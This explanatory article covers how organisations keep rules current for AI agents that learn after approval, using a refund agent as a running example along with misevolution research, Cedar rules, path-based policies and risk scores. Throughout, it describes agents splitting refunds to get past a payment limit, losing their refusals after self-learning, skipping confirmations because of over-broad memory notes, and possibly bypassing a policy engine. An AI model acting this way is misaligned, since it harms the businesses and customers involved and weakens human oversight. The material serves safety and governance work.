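# Keeping rules current for AI agents that learn: risk scoring, change detection and rule revision

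## Why fixed rules fall behind agents that learn

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out through a tool such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system, reads the result and chooses the next step. Its mistakes can go beyond the bad answers a chatbot might give, because it can delete files or pay the wrong person. Organisations therefore write rules for what their agents may do, and someone tests each agent against those rules and approves it before it starts work. But many agents keep changing after approval. Developers swap the model inside them, and agents increasingly keep notes on past jobs, save procedures for reuse and write their own tools. A *learning agent* is any AI system that acts through tools and whose behaviour changes after approval, whether because of new weights (the numerical settings that training gives a model),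 new memory, new tools or new instructions.

The rules that govern an agent make up its *rule set*. (Technical papers often call this a "policy", but in machine learning that word also means the agent's own way of choosing actions.) Rules exist at three levels. The closest to the agent is software, where a *guardrail* is a program that allows an action, refuses it or escalates it to a person before it takes effect. The second is company frameworks, documents in which a developer or user of AI commits itself to certain tests, safeguards and sign-offs. The third is law, such as the European Union's AI Act, which binds companies from outside and which only public authorities can amend. The levels differ greatly in speed and detail, but at each one people write rules based on their understanding at the time of what agents do.

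### A refund agent and three sources of change

An online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a week (all the numbers in this example are illustrative). The agent reads customers' requests, looks up the orders and may issue payments. It also keeps a memory of past cases, which it consults when a new one comes in. Its rules let it pay up to €200 on its own for purchases less than 30 days old, if it judges the complaint to be well founded. Everything else goes to a member of staff. When the shop approved the agent in January, the agent paid 60% of requests itself. By April it paid 75%. The guardrail kept every payment within the €200 and 30-day limits, and nobody at the shop changed the code.

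The increase could have come from the vendor. If the shop rents its language model, a new version may be more likely to accept a customer's claim. The increase could also have come from the agent's own learning, since its memory now holds a note that customers who got their money back left high ratings. Or the agent may have adapted to the rules. Suppose the guardrail escalated a €350 refund, and a later attempt to send the same sum as two payments of €175 went through. An agent that remembers both cases can get past the limit by splitting refunds. Adaptation to the rules can use the same memory as other learning, so the two are hard to tell apart from outside, but they need different repairs. The shop can delete a bad note about ratings, but it has to rewrite the payment limit.

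A single approval can miss all of these changes, but some are harder to catch than others. A vendor's update happens on a specific date, so a business that fixes the version it uses, or insists on notice, can rerun its tests. The agent's own learning happens in small steps during ordinary work, and no step looks like a release. Adaptation to the rules is even harder to catch in testing, because most of it can begin only after the rules are in force and the agent has encountered them.

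Guardrails alone do not close the gap. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue that an agent can stay fully authorised and still become unsafe with no change to its code. Their targets include Cedar, the rule language behind the permission checks on Amazon's agent platform. Such a check evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it can determine whether the rules permit a payment but not whether the pattern of payments has changed. Each of the refund agent's April payments would pass it. The paper presents an argument and a software design and leaves measurements to later work, but the point about Cedar doesn't depend on them because it follows from how a check without memory works.

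In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe how information that was harmless where an agent picked it up can do harm once the agent has stored it, generalised it and reused it in another setting. They distinguish *stateful* agents, which keep a memory between turns, from *adaptive* agents, which update that memory from experience, and *self-evolving* agents, which make the updates themselves while they run. A test before launch doesn't cover any of the updates that come afterwards. The researchers also point out that evidence that an update was useful on one task does not give the agent permission to apply it more widely.

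### The misevolution study

How much does an agent's own learning actually cost in safety? Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tried to measure it. Their word *misevolution* means that an agent improves itself from experience and, without anyone intending it, ends up doing harm. They describe an agent as four components, $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$: the model, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the order of steps, or the division of labour among several models). After task $i$ the agent updates itself:

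$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the record of what the agent did and $r_i$ is the feedback it received. The approval test covers $\theta_0$, but after a thousand tasks the shop is running $\theta_{1000}$, which nobody has tested. Designers typically choose $f$ to maximise task performance, so the update itself does not protect the properties that the approval test checked.

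Each component gives one pathway. For the model pathway, Shao and colleagues tested systems that had trained on tasks they generated themselves: four Absolute-Zero models, which alternate between setting and solving coding problems; AgentGen, which builds on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1; and SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. The Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models all scored lower on safety tests after self-training, and SEAgent got worse in most risk categories. After training, SEAgent no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites, as it had before. The team also repeated the Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps, testing safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually.

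They tested memory and workflow with RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code, before and after the agent had learned. The memory agent, SE-Agent, ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and drew strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The workflow system, AFlow, ran on Qwen2.5-72B and rearranged its own steps over 20 iterations to do better on harmless programming exercises.

| Pathway | Measure on RedCode-Gen | Before | After |
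|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The two rates presumably do not add up to 100% because the judging scale also has grades for irrelevant and half-finished code. AFlow's final workflow looked harmless. It produced three answers and selected one, but the selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which for a malware request means the more complete malware.

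The tool results show that agents are careless when they extend themselves with new tools. Unlike the other results, they include no earlier measurement, so they do not show that the agents used to be more careful. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking archives, and then faced a similar job with a security trap, such as an archive that might overwrite a system file. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely on the later job in 65.5% of cases on average. The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" for leading models, but 76% is the result for GPT-4o alone, the worst of the eight. The team also planted malicious code in eight popular public code projects and offered the resulting 371 tainted samples to agents as material for new tools. The most careful model rejected 7.28% of them.

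Shao and colleagues tested a situation very close to that of the refund agent. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned, and gave seven models these histories as memories. On average, the models then chose an action that had rated well but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases. Without the memories, they never did. In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent accumulated its own memories over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. The exact round should be given little weight, since each check used only ten test queries and the simulation used a single model. But the collapse was sudden,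 unlike the gradual decline in self-training, and a monitor tuned to slow drift may not detect such a change until the damage is under way.

The researchers' fixes only partly worked. When they told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above its initial 0.6%. Extra safety training after self-training raised one Absolute-Zero model's safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its initial rate.

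### Replications and later results

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) comes closest to replicating the memory result. The researchers let agents on seven language models collect experience from harmless tasks only, kept the models' weights fixed, and measured how often the agents then carried out harmful requests. The rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

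They also checked whether the memories did harm merely by lengthening the prompt, since long prompts can degrade a model's behaviour whatever they contain. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o complied with 38% of harmful requests, compared with 51% with memories and 37% with neither. The content of the memories therefore accounted for almost all of the increase. Memories of finished jobs show an agent how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Agents that also stored their refusals stayed safer, but they began to fail at harmless tasks.

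Before-and-after totals also leave the cause of a decline uncertain. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, object that Shao and colleagues never tied particular failures to particular updates, so chance or some other factor could account for part of the decline. They instead gave the same tasks to each self-updating personal assistant and to a twin that could not update. Across 3,435 attempts each, the updating agents failed on safety 1,105 times (about 32%) and the twins 833 times (about 24%). An automated search generated these attempts, which probably widens the gap. The paper also reports failure rates of 43.9% against 0%, but only for cases the search selected because the updating agent failed and its twin did not, so those figures don't show how common such failures are. On the selected cases, the updating agents also completed more tasks (47.2% against 35.7%), which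 is why companies want agents that learn.

A refund agent will also get requests from fraudsters. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed malicious tasks into the learning phase, then examined the procedures that agents saved for reuse. Agents saved unsafe procedures in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and in 15 of those combinations they later did harm in a fresh session that contained only innocent requests. All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so the 21 combinations are less varied than they sound.

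In the result most relevant to payments, an agent's own notes led it to skip necessary checks without any fraudster's involvement. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had users tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation during trivial coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote itself a note, which the researchers loaded into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. In one of these, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took an irreversible step without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%.

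Part of the explanation is that a note can omit the condition under which a permission applied. Suppose acting without a check is right in one context, $c_0$, and harmful elsewhere. An agent that exactly follows the note "act without checking, in $c_0$" does no harm, but if the note omits "in $c_0$", the rate of harmful actions rises from zero to $P(x \neq c_0)$, the share of situations $x$ outside that context. If a manager waives confirmation for refunds of delivery charges, and those make up 70% of the refund agent's work (again an illustrative figure), the shortened note leads to an unchecked payment in the other 30%. Raters judged 93% of 599 such notes to be broader than the user's instruction. Yet those ratings did not reliably predict which agents would act unsafely, and even complete transcripts, which omit nothing, raised the unsafe rate to between 10% and 60%. A shop therefore has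 to test how its agent acts on its notes, because reading them is not enough to establish that the agent is safe. Liang and colleagues chose only test tasks where the old permission did not apply, so their unsafe rates describe how agents behave in such cases, not how often those cases arise in a real business.

### The cycle of keeping rules current

If the agent keeps changing, approval has to be one stage in a cycle. People write rules in a form that someone can check and later change. They score agents and actions for risk to decide where to focus scrutiny, and they watch for changes in behaviour, including drift too gradual to show in any single action. When an agent has changed, someone decides whether it needs fresh approval. People use the failures that these checks miss to revise the rules, and they need to test each revised rule on both old and new cases before releasing it. Then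 the cycle starts again, partly because agents adapt to the new rules, sometimes by *rule gaming*, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A strategy is an agent's way of pursuing its task, and *policy lag* is the time between the first use of a harmful new strategy and the day a rule that covers it takes effect. If the refund agent first splits a payment on 1 March, and a limit on the total refund per order takes effect on 12 April, the lag is six weeks. At 20 split refunds a week, the shop will have paid out 120 of them by then.

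## Writing rules that can be checked and changed

The form of a rule determines how easily people can check and change it. The shop's €200 refund limit could be a sentence in the instructions that the language model reads before each job. It could also be an *executable rule*, a few lines of code that a separate program evaluates whenever the agent tries to make a payment. Or the shop could train a *classifier*, a model that learns from labelled examples to tell acceptable refunds from unacceptable ones, and refuse any payment with a bad score.

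| Form | Who can read it | Same decision on the same case? | What a revision takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain language | Anyone | Not reliably | Editing a sentence, then testing how the agent now interprets it |
| Executable rule | Engineers, and other staff with some help | Yes, if the inputs are the same | Editing a few lines, running automatic checks and redeploying |
| Trained classifier | Nobody (people can study only its examples and decisions) | Usually, but a small change of wording can flip the result | New labelled examples, retraining and fresh tests |

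### Instructions, code and classifiers

Instructions are the easiest rules to write and the least dependable. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were given their rules as instructions in three simulated jobs: airline customer service, a voice assistant in a car, and work on medical records. A separate program recorded violations but did not prevent them. Agents broke at least one rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, and the rate was highest on tasks written to provoke violations. In the airline job, GPT-5 broke rules in 20% of tasks, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. Stronger models help, but a 20% violation rate is still far too high for an agent that makes payments.

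Results also vary from run to run. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 50 airline tasks four times each, with its randomness setting at zero. It succeeded in 62% of attempts, but succeeded all four times on only 44% of tasks. Some of those failures are ordinary mistakes, and the simulated customer, also a language model, may account for some of the variation.

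When a rule is executable, the decision doesn't depend on how the model interprets it. In the rule language Cedar, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, a rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who is acting, what they are doing and to what) and a condition, such as a refund below $500. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, so it refuses anything the rules don't mention. Forbid rules are still useful because, as AWS points out, they hold even if a colleague later writes a permit rule that is too broad. Cedar rules are also simple to revise. In an AWS walkthrough, the refund limit is a single statement in its own file, which an engineer can edit and redeploy. For emergencies, AWS gives a forbid rule with no conditions, which stops every tool call at once. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues,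 2026) classes Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent software, as a general-purpose rule language and Cedar as one specialised for permissions.

When Hong and colleagues enforced their rules in code, recorded violations necessarily fell to zero because the same checks both blocked and counted them. The more informative result is that the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. In the car job their success rate rose from 59% to 72%, and in the airline job GPT-5 stayed level (68% and 70%). The researchers attribute this to the error message that came with a refusal, which named the broken rule so the agent could try a permitted route. An agent with a memory can also learn the limits from these messages.

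Code can check only rules that someone can state precisely. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) in the three rule sets, 88 of them with simple checks. The other 33 concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. The 74% is a rough guide, since a language model wrote one of the rule sets. Similarly, code can check the refund agent's €200 and 30-day limits, but it cannot determine whether a complaint is well founded.

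The shop needs a model for that judgement. A classifier can pick up patterns that nobody managed to write down, but it makes violations rarer rather than impossible. A classifier can also work inside an executable rule. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer's write-up, describes Cedar rules that call Amazon's classifiers and compare their scores with a threshold, which is 0.2 by default for one classifier. Anyone can read and change the threshold, but 0.2 has a clear meaning only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the event happens.

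### Translating prose into code

Most organisations already have their rules in prose and need to translate them into code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that existing methods typically leave this to a language model and don't validate the result. A correct translation would decide every possible case as the prose does, but nobody can test this directly because the prose is ambiguous. *AutoCedar* (2026) checks part of the translation by using a solver, a program that proves statements about code, to establish whether generated Cedar rules meet formal targets. But AutoCedar also writes the targets, so the same misreading of the prose could appear in both the rules and the targets.

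The results can be hard to interpret even when the code is sound. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had one model draft Cedar rules from 88 written requirements for the medical agent. Cedar's tools rejected faulty code, and a second model compared the draft with the requirements. They then replayed recorded runs against the finished rules. On 300 tasks not designed to provoke a violation, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

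Mondl and colleagues, who work for the vendor Sondera, present this as evidence of broad coverage. It could also mean that the rules would stop the agent from doing its job. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change, and an agent in a replay can't respond to a refusal by complying. The test measured coverage but not how much useful work the agent could still do, so it can't show whether the rules are thorough or obstructive.

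### Rules about sequences of actions

Even a perfect set of rules about single actions misses harm that comes from a combination. The refund agent may read the customer database, because it has to look up orders, and it may send emails, because it has to answer customers. If it reads the database and then emails an outside address, it may have leaked customer data, although each action was permitted. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", therefore define a rule as a function of what the agent has done so far:

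$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent and $P_i = (s_1, \ldots, s_i)$ is its path, the list of steps it has completed in the current task, each with a type, an input and an output. Its proposed next action is $s^*$, and $\Sigma$ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that $s^*$ would break rule $j$. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same inputs gets the same result. A separate program, the policy engine, evaluates the function before each action.

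The rule against leaks then looks like this:

$$\pi_{\text{leak}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s^* \text{ is an external email and } P_i \text{ contains a database read} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the agent proposes to read the database, the path is empty, so the result is 0 and the engine allows the read. When the agent then proposes the email, the path contains the read, so the result is 1 and the engine blocks the email. In the opposite order, the engine allows both actions because the agent sends the email before it has seen any data. An ordinary permission check is a special case that ignores the path and tests only whether an action's type is on the agent's list, so it returns 0 for both actions in either order.

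Taken literally, the leak rule would also stop the agent from writing to customers about their own refunds. A workable version would exempt the address on the order or accept a recorded approval from staff. Kaptein and colleagues also describe a graded version, which divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data touched so far by the top of the scale, so that data at level 4 of 5 gives an external email a score of 0.8. The engine combines the results of all the rules into one score:

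$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If two rules return 0.8 and 0.3, the combined score is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.86$. But twenty rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, which could block an action that no single rule would stop. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The combined score is also a true probability only if violations of different rules are independent, which is rarely the case for two rules about the same email.

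The engine can keep a short summary of the path, such as whether the agent has read customer data and how many steps it has taken, instead of rereading the whole path each time. The same method makes sequence rules possible in Cedar, which has no memory of its own. In Mondl and colleagues' system, another program works out facts from the history, such as whether a call concerns a different patient from the one the session began with, and passes them to Cedar with each request. But a path covers only one task. If a customer comes back the next day for the second half of a split refund, the path is empty again, so the running total for each order has to be kept in $\Sigma$ or in the shop's own order records.

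Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and two of the three work at Kyvvu, which develops the implementation they describe. They acknowledge that Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet calibrated. They also note that an agent that can run code might bypass the engine or bundle several actions into a script that the engine treats as one step, and that gradual drift may stay below the threshold at every step.

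The most serious limit for learning agents is the assumption that agents do not model the governance layer to plan paths that stay under its thresholds. Kaptein and colleagues find this reasonable for current agents, which in their view have no lasting model of themselves across tasks and no incentive to get around the rules. But they call the assumption fragile and say it could fail for an agent with long-term memory, access to its own scores and a goal that conflicts with the rules. The refund agent already has the memory, and it can infer something about its scores from every refusal. It can learn from this experience to split refunds, without any deeper understanding of the engine.

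### When the written rule is wrong

An agent that splits a refund keeps to the rule as written. Choi and colleagues describe this kind of problem by distinguishing the specified rules, $\pi_{\text{spec}}$, from the rules the organisation actually needs, $\pi_{\text{req}}$. Each assigns "permit" or "deny" to every combination of a situation $\sigma$ and an action $a$. The gap between them is the set of combinations on which they disagree:

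$$\text{Gap} = \{(\sigma, a) \mid \pi_{\text{spec}}(\sigma, a) \neq \pi_{\text{req}}(\sigma, a)\}$$

An agent commits an *execution failure* when it breaks the written rule, and an *alignment failure* when it follows the rule but does something the organisation didn't want. For example, a shop may intend a limit to apply to the whole order but write it as a limit on each payment. An agent that has already paid out €175 on an order can then pay another €175 without breaking the written rule, even though the total exceeds what the shop intended. Making the agent better at following instructions would not prevent the second payment.

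Choi and colleagues tested alignment failures separately, using a simulated customer service benchmark in which some expected answers contradict the written rules. They treat the expected answer as what the business really wanted, while other researchers correct these contradictions as mistakes. In one case, the rules allow travel insurance refunds for health or weather reasons, and the expected answer extends them to other unforeseen events. In another, the rules let customers exchange an item only for a different version, but the expected answer lets someone swap a broken chair for an identical one. A third rule offers compensation for a delay only to passengers who want to change or cancel, and the expected answer drops that condition. The team wrote three variants of each of ten such tasks: a simpler one, one with a different customer and one with distractions.

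For each thing a tool can do, PolicyBank keeps notes on when it applies, what to verify, who is eligible and how to proceed. After every task, a second model reads the transcript and a developer's feedback, then adds a note, revises one or changes nothing. The variants came straight after the original task, so they tested whether one correction carried over to similar cases. The table compares success rates on the variants for PolicyBank and ReasoningBank, an earlier method that also learns from failures.

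| Job and model | No memory | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 45% | 72% |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 45% | 78% |

The paper's headline claim, that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap to a human, comes from the first row. The agent reached 90% there with clarifications written by a person, and (74 − 1)/(90 − 1) is 82%. The first row also best fits the paper's statement that existing memory methods have near-zero success, but even there ReasoningBank reached 23%.

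Much of the gain depends on the developer's feedback. When the feedback was only "pass" or "fail", the success rate in the first row was 31%, and the agent never got the same variant right in all four attempts. When the feedback included an explanation, the success rate was 74%, and the rate for getting all four attempts right was 48%. An explanation such as "compensation should have been offered" nearly states the missing rule, so PolicyBank mostly saves people the work of finding the faulty clause and rewording it. The rewording can also introduce errors. After the insurance correction, the revised note was so broad that the agent allowed a voluntary cancellation that the original wording would have ruled out, and the system narrowed the note only after further feedback.

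In all three examples the written rule was too strict. A loophole such as the split refund arises when a rule is too loose, and it is harder to find through feedback because customers complain about a wrongful refusal but rarely about a refund they shouldn't have received. PolicyBank's notes are still text that a model has to interpret, and Choi and colleagues see them as a complement to enforcement in code.

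### Where the check should run

A check can run inside the agent's own program or in a separate one between the agent and its tools. Kaptein and colleagues argue for the separate program because an agent that can write code could in principle write code that skips an internal check, and nobody can audit or update such a check independently of the agent. They also distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine but could leave the call out, from enforced compliance, where no action can happen without that call. On the platform AWS describes, tool calls pass through a gateway that applies Cedar rules. The shop could strengthen this by giving the payment credentials only to the gateway, so the agent has no other way to move money.

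*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs in the same process as the agents it governs and offers, in Microsoft's words, "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". The paper proposes a layer, modelled on an operating system, that also monitors what a tool does while it is running, because a call with harmless-looking inputs can start other programs.

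The argument for outside checks rests mainly on design reasoning, and measurements don't yet show how much the location of the checks matters. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested an external layer for robots in 1,000 simulated trials. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, but rival methods that screened actions in advance did equally well. The external layer's advantage came from monitoring during execution. When conditions drifted, this monitoring reduced the share of runs that continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

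A separate program can also break down. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that the engine then block everything wherever regulation demands guaranteed control. In the shop, staff would handle all refunds until the engine works again.

### The refund rule in full

A rule that people will have to revise needs more than a condition. It needs an owner who answers for it, a purpose, a version number, a review date and a default for cases it doesn't cover. Mondl and colleagues also label each rule with the passage it implements, so that a change in the handbook leads straight to the code. Cedar allows such labels, which start with an @ sign. The shop's revised limit (with illustrative details) could read:

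```
@id("refund-limit")
@owner("Head of customer service")
@purpose("Keep staff in charge of large refunds")
@source("Refund handbook, section 4")
@version("2, in force from 12 April 2026")
@review("12 July 2026")
@otherwise("Send the request to staff")
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.refunded_so_far_cents + context.amount_cents <= 20000 &&
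  context.days_since_purchase < 30
};
```

Version 1 compared each payment by itself with the limit. Version 2 adds any earlier refunds on the order, so a first payment of €175 goes through but a second does not. Two payments sent at the same moment could still both pass, because each would be checked against a running total of zero. Kaptein and colleagues admit that Kyvvu's shared record can miss violations in this way under heavy use. The shop's payment system therefore has to reserve the first amount before evaluating the second.

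The rule is a permit, so if the running total is missing, the condition fails and Cedar refuses the payment. Mondl and colleagues' published rules instead start with a base rule that permits everything. Their rules about history forbid an action only when the session record is present, so they don't block a call without the record. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny" and ignores the labels when it decides, so the guardrail has to read the "otherwise" line and pass the case to staff. Raghav and colleagues would build this into the language by attaching a list of duties to each decision, such as getting approval or writing a log entry.

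If the log also records the version in force at each step, as Kaptein and colleagues advise, the shop can later show that the rules allowed a split refund on 11 April. Software can schedule the July review, but according to TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk*, the organisation still has to decide how much business risk it will tolerate. The reviewer can compare the agent's behaviour with the purpose line. If the agent starts granting one customer €190 on each of five orders, every payment satisfies the condition, but the reviewer can see from the purpose line that the rule needs a third version.

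## Scoring the risk of an agent and of an action

A reviewer might notice five €190 refunds to one customer, but reviewers have limited time, and the €200 limit helps little in deciding which refunds to check. Under that limit, a €199 refund to a new account is treated the same as a €5 refund to a regular customer. A *risk score* is a number that a program assigns to an agent or an action to decide how much scrutiny it gets.

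Agents and actions need separate scores. The agent score sets the agent's tier of oversight, which covers how much of its work staff sample, which monitors run on it and who has to approve changes. The shop calculates this score when it approves the agent and again when the agent changes. Just before the agent makes a payment or sends an email, the action score determines whether the guardrail allows the action, sends it to a person or refuses it. The shop needs action scores because, with only an agent score, it would have to treat looking up an order like issuing a payment. It also needs the agent score to decide how closely to watch for slow changes that no single action reveals.

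### Rating the whole agent

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose an Agentic Risk Score built from four ratings, each from 1 to 3. Autonomy ($A$) is how far the agent acts without a person. Reversibility ($R$) concerns how hard its harm is to undo, blast radius ($B$) is how far the harm spreads, and policy mutability rate ($M$) is how often the agent's own behaviour changes. The score is a weighted average:

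$$\text{score} = w_A A + w_R R + w_B B + w_M M$$

Each institution chooses its own weights, which must add up to one, so the score also lies between 1 and 3. A system that scores 2.5 or more (a provisional threshold) must have engineering controls, including a drift monitor, a kill switch and a limit on what the agent may do alone.

The refund agent pays customers without asking anyone, so its autonomy is 3. The shop can recover some wrong refunds, at a cost (2). A fault would hurt the shop but not other companies (2), and the agent's memory changes after every case (3). With equal weights the score is (3 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.5, which just reaches the threshold. A shop that cares most about the damage might instead use weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. This lowers the score to 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.2, so the controls are no longer mandatory for the same agent.

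An obvious objection is that the weights determine the ranking. The ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they put cases in order without measuring the distance between them. A 3 for blast radius is worse than a 2, but nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, or as large as a step in autonomy. An average assumes both. For example, with equal weights, two agents rated 3, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 2, 1 score 1.5 and 1.75. Relabeling the top grade as 5 keeps every grade in the same order, but the scores become 2.0 and 1.75, which reverses the ranking.

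The objection is correct for the refund agent. Its score is $2 + w_A + w_M$, which is 2.5 or higher exactly when autonomy and mutability together carry at least half the weight. Aldridge and Krawciw rate several other systems, mostly with ranges and without totals. The table uses the top of each range. The hedge fund is Situational Awareness, where people made the trades. Its assets reportedly fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion within weeks in July 2026, after margin calls forced it to sell its public shares.

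| System | A, R, B, M | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Customer-facing agent | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.25 | 2.1 |
| Trading agent that learns as it trades | 3, 3, 2, 3 | 2.75 | 2.6 |
| News-trading strategy built on a language model | 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2.25 | 2.4 |
| Hedge fund run by people | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The fund needs the controls under the weights that exempt the refund agent, but under equal weights the refund agent needs them and the fund doesn't. Aldridge and Krawciw use the fund to argue against scoring autonomy and mutability alone, but an equal average of all four ratings also leaves it below the threshold. They also suggest that the news-trading strategy needs the controls under any weighting that gives "material weight" to vendor dependency or blast radius. However, blast radius would need at least half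 of the total weight, and vendor dependency isn't one of the four ratings. Customer-facing agents fall below the threshold under both sets of weights, yet the paper's 90-day plan requires ceilings for every one of them.

The score is more dependable at the extremes. An agent with no rating above 2 can never score above 2, whatever the weights, and an agent with four 3s always scores 3. For mixed cases, an overseer learns more from the four ratings than from their average. The shop can at least set its weights before it rates any agent, so that nobody chooses them to get a particular result. It can also add a rule that a 3 for blast radius triggers the controls regardless of the average. Aldridge and Krawciw call the score "a triage instrument, not a validated risk metric".

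They also apply the reversibility scale in opposite directions. A payments agent that wrongly declines a customer does irreversible harm but gets a 1, while the hedge fund, whose reversibility was "impaired", gets 2 to 3. If a high score means high risk, the payments agent should get a 3. At the bottom of its range (3, 1, 2, 2), that correction would raise its equally weighted score from 2.0 to 2.5 and bring it under the mandatory controls. Anyone who adopts the score should first define each grade.

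### Setting the threshold for an action

An action score is most useful when it is a probability of harm, because the threshold for review then follows from costs. Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers, a staff review costs $8 and a payment to a fraudster loses $5,000 (illustrative figures). If the next payment is fraudulent with probability $p$, letting it through costs $5,000 × $p$ on average. Reviewing it costs $8 either way, provided that reviewers always catch the fraud. Review is therefore worthwhile when

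$$5000\,p > 8, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{8}{5000} = 0.16\%$$

So the company should review even a payment that is 99.8% likely to be legitimate. For a €175 refund and an €8 review, the threshold is higher, about 4.6%, because less money is at stake. If reviewers catch only a share $d$ of the fraud, the payment's threshold rises to $8/(5000d)$, which is 0.32% when they catch half.

Refusing a payment also has a cost, because the supplier may be honest. If turning away an honest supplier costs $40, refusal costs $40 × $(1-p)$ on average, which is less than the $8 review once $p$ exceeds 80%. The guardrail should then allow payments with $p$ below 0.16%, send those between 0.16% and 80% to staff, and refuse the rest.

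Many fraud systems decide without staff, and Aldridge and Krawciw argue that their operators usually get the costs wrong. They write $c_{FN}$ for the loss when an agent approves a fraudulent payment and $c_{FP}$ for the harm when it declines an honest one. Declining is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

With $40 and $5,000, this gives a threshold of 0.79%. Companies tend to set $c_{FP}$ too low because their accounts show fraud losses but not the loss of customers who leave after a wrongful refusal. If $c_{FP}$ is set at $4, the threshold drops to 0.08%, and the agent declines many more honest customers while the fraud figures improve. Aldridge and Krawciw want someone outside the team that runs the model to approve the ratio of the two costs. They also want a check on who gets refused, because a system that cuts fraud regardless of other effects may do so by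 declining customers from particular areas or with particular kinds of names.

Thresholds for single actions don't limit the total. If the agent makes 1,000 payments a week, each with a 0.1% chance of fraud, all of them pass and one a week is fraudulent on average. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore add a rolling ceiling:

$$\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}[t-\Delta,\,t]} v(a) \le K(s)$$

Here $v(a)$ is the size of an action's consequences, and the sum covers everything the agent did in the last period $\Delta$. Once the total passes $K(s)$, the ceiling for agent $s$, the agent cannot act alone until someone has reviewed it. The refund agent might have a ceiling of €6,000 a day, which would stop a sudden wave of split refunds but not a few each day. If several agents run on the same vendor's model, the company should also cap their combined total, since one update could change how they all behave at once.

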